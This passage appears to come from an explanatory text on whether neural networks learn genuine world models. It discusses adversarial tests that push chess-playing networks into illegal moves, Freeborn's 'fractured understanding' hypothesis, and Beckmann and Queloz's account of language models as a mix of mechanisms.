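The first network may still have had a model of the solar system, despite the failure to find Newton's forces in it. An orrery is a model of the solar system that doesn't represent those forces. A network could predict orbits very well by tracking positions and speeds, or by using something like Kepler's ellipses. Newton's laws save the most space when the data also include moons, tides and cannonballs, because the same laws then replace many separate regularities. A network trained only on orbits would save less space by using them.

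### Forcing illegal moves in chess

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* uses an opponent to search for gaps. The study covers 24 chess networks, each with 86 million parameters, trained on random games and on games between people or chess programs. Those trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary tests.

The opponent plays only legal moves and is designed to make the network play an illegal one, rather than to win. Its most effective strategy is to play the move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The table shows how often two networks eventually made an illegal move. The researchers started 1,000 games from openings in the training data. For the network trained on human games, they also started games from random positions.

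| Network and starting position | Against random moves (%) | Against the most effective strategy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games, familiar openings | 67.3 | 97.2 |
| 16 million human games, familiar openings | 10.7 | about 38.5 |
| 16 million human games, after 60 random moves | 49.5 | 86.4 |

The network trained on human games seemed fairly reliable until it was tested on unusual positions. The researchers conclude that it had not learned the general rules of chess. We would expect this if it had learned local rules that cover the positions that arise in human games but not others. Training on random games did not prevent such failures, although random data had helped with taxi routes and Othello.

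The standard is demanding, because one illegal move in a whole game counts as a failure. Few people could play dozens of moves from memory, in absurd positions, without attempting an illegal one. A network that chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would still make an illegal one in about 7 per cent of games where it moved 75 times. An opponent that looks for weak points at every turn can raise that figure a lot, but this would not show that the network lacks an internal model of the board.

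Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks do not use an abstract board, since a board does not depend on the length of the game. A simpler possibility is that networks of this design learn a separate set of numbers for each position in a sequence, and training never adjusted the numbers for the later positions. A network could represent the board well and still fail for this reason.

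### Fractured understanding

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* gives a general explanation of such results, which Freeborn calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, neural networks often understand real regularities, but their understanding tends to consist of many pieces, each reliable in its own area, instead of a few principles that apply everywhere. A small change in the input can move a network from one piece to another and abruptly change its behaviour, even if nothing important has changed in the world.

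The psychologist Gary Marcus trained a network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers as training data. The network answered correctly for nearby even numbers it had not seen but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. It had learned a regularity in its data, but not the one a person would have noticed.

Freeborn borrows a term from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part gives no support to the others. A network that has memorised half the table for addition modulo 113 is monstrous in this sense, because a correct answer for one pair gives no reason to trust its answer for another. Once the network has learned to add by rotation, a single procedure produces all its answers, so each correct answer is evidence that the others are correct.

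Large networks have room for many local rules, and training improves them in small steps, so they may reach a collection of useful shortcuts before they find a general principle. Once the shortcuts predict well, replacing them would reduce the loss very little. According to Freeborn, to learn the general principle a network usually needs some further pressure towards simplicity, such as weight decay, and a task with a simple rule that its design can represent. Both conditions held for the network trained on addition modulo 113.

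Freeborn does not regard fractured understanding as false, since much of what people know has the same form. A physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and would probably miss one thrown on the Moon. But unlike a model that has only local rules, the physicist also knows the equations and can use them when habit fails.

### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz reach a similar view, but stress that mechanisms of very different quality can work on the same task at the same time. They describe a language model as a "motley mix of mechanisms", which includes recited text, crude shortcuts, representations of facts and general procedures. The model's output combines the results of a great many mechanisms that seldom interact.

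For example, when Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of many sports. The name independently raises the score of "basketball" and lowers the scores of the alternatives. The answer comes from the sum of these effects.

Beckmann and Queloz also cite an experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues that partly separates the mechanisms. Merullo's team removed the parameters that affect a network's predictions on only a few inputs and kept those that affect many. This suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts, but left logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a supplied text largely intact.

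A model can contain a mechanism that reasons correctly and still give a wrong answer, because other mechanisms can override it. In experiments on syllogisms, researchers found a circuit in a language model that correctly follows the logical form of an argument. But the model was less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, such as "All apples are vegetations", than one of the same form with sensible premises. Circuits that respond to the plausibility of the content had overridden the one that responds to logic.

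Beckmann and Queloz argue that this mixture weakens the case for trusting a model, even one that performs well on many tests. People also rely on shortcuts, but they can notice when a shortcut conflicts with a principle and override it, and they look for simpler principles that explain more. Language models seem to lack this kind of central control.
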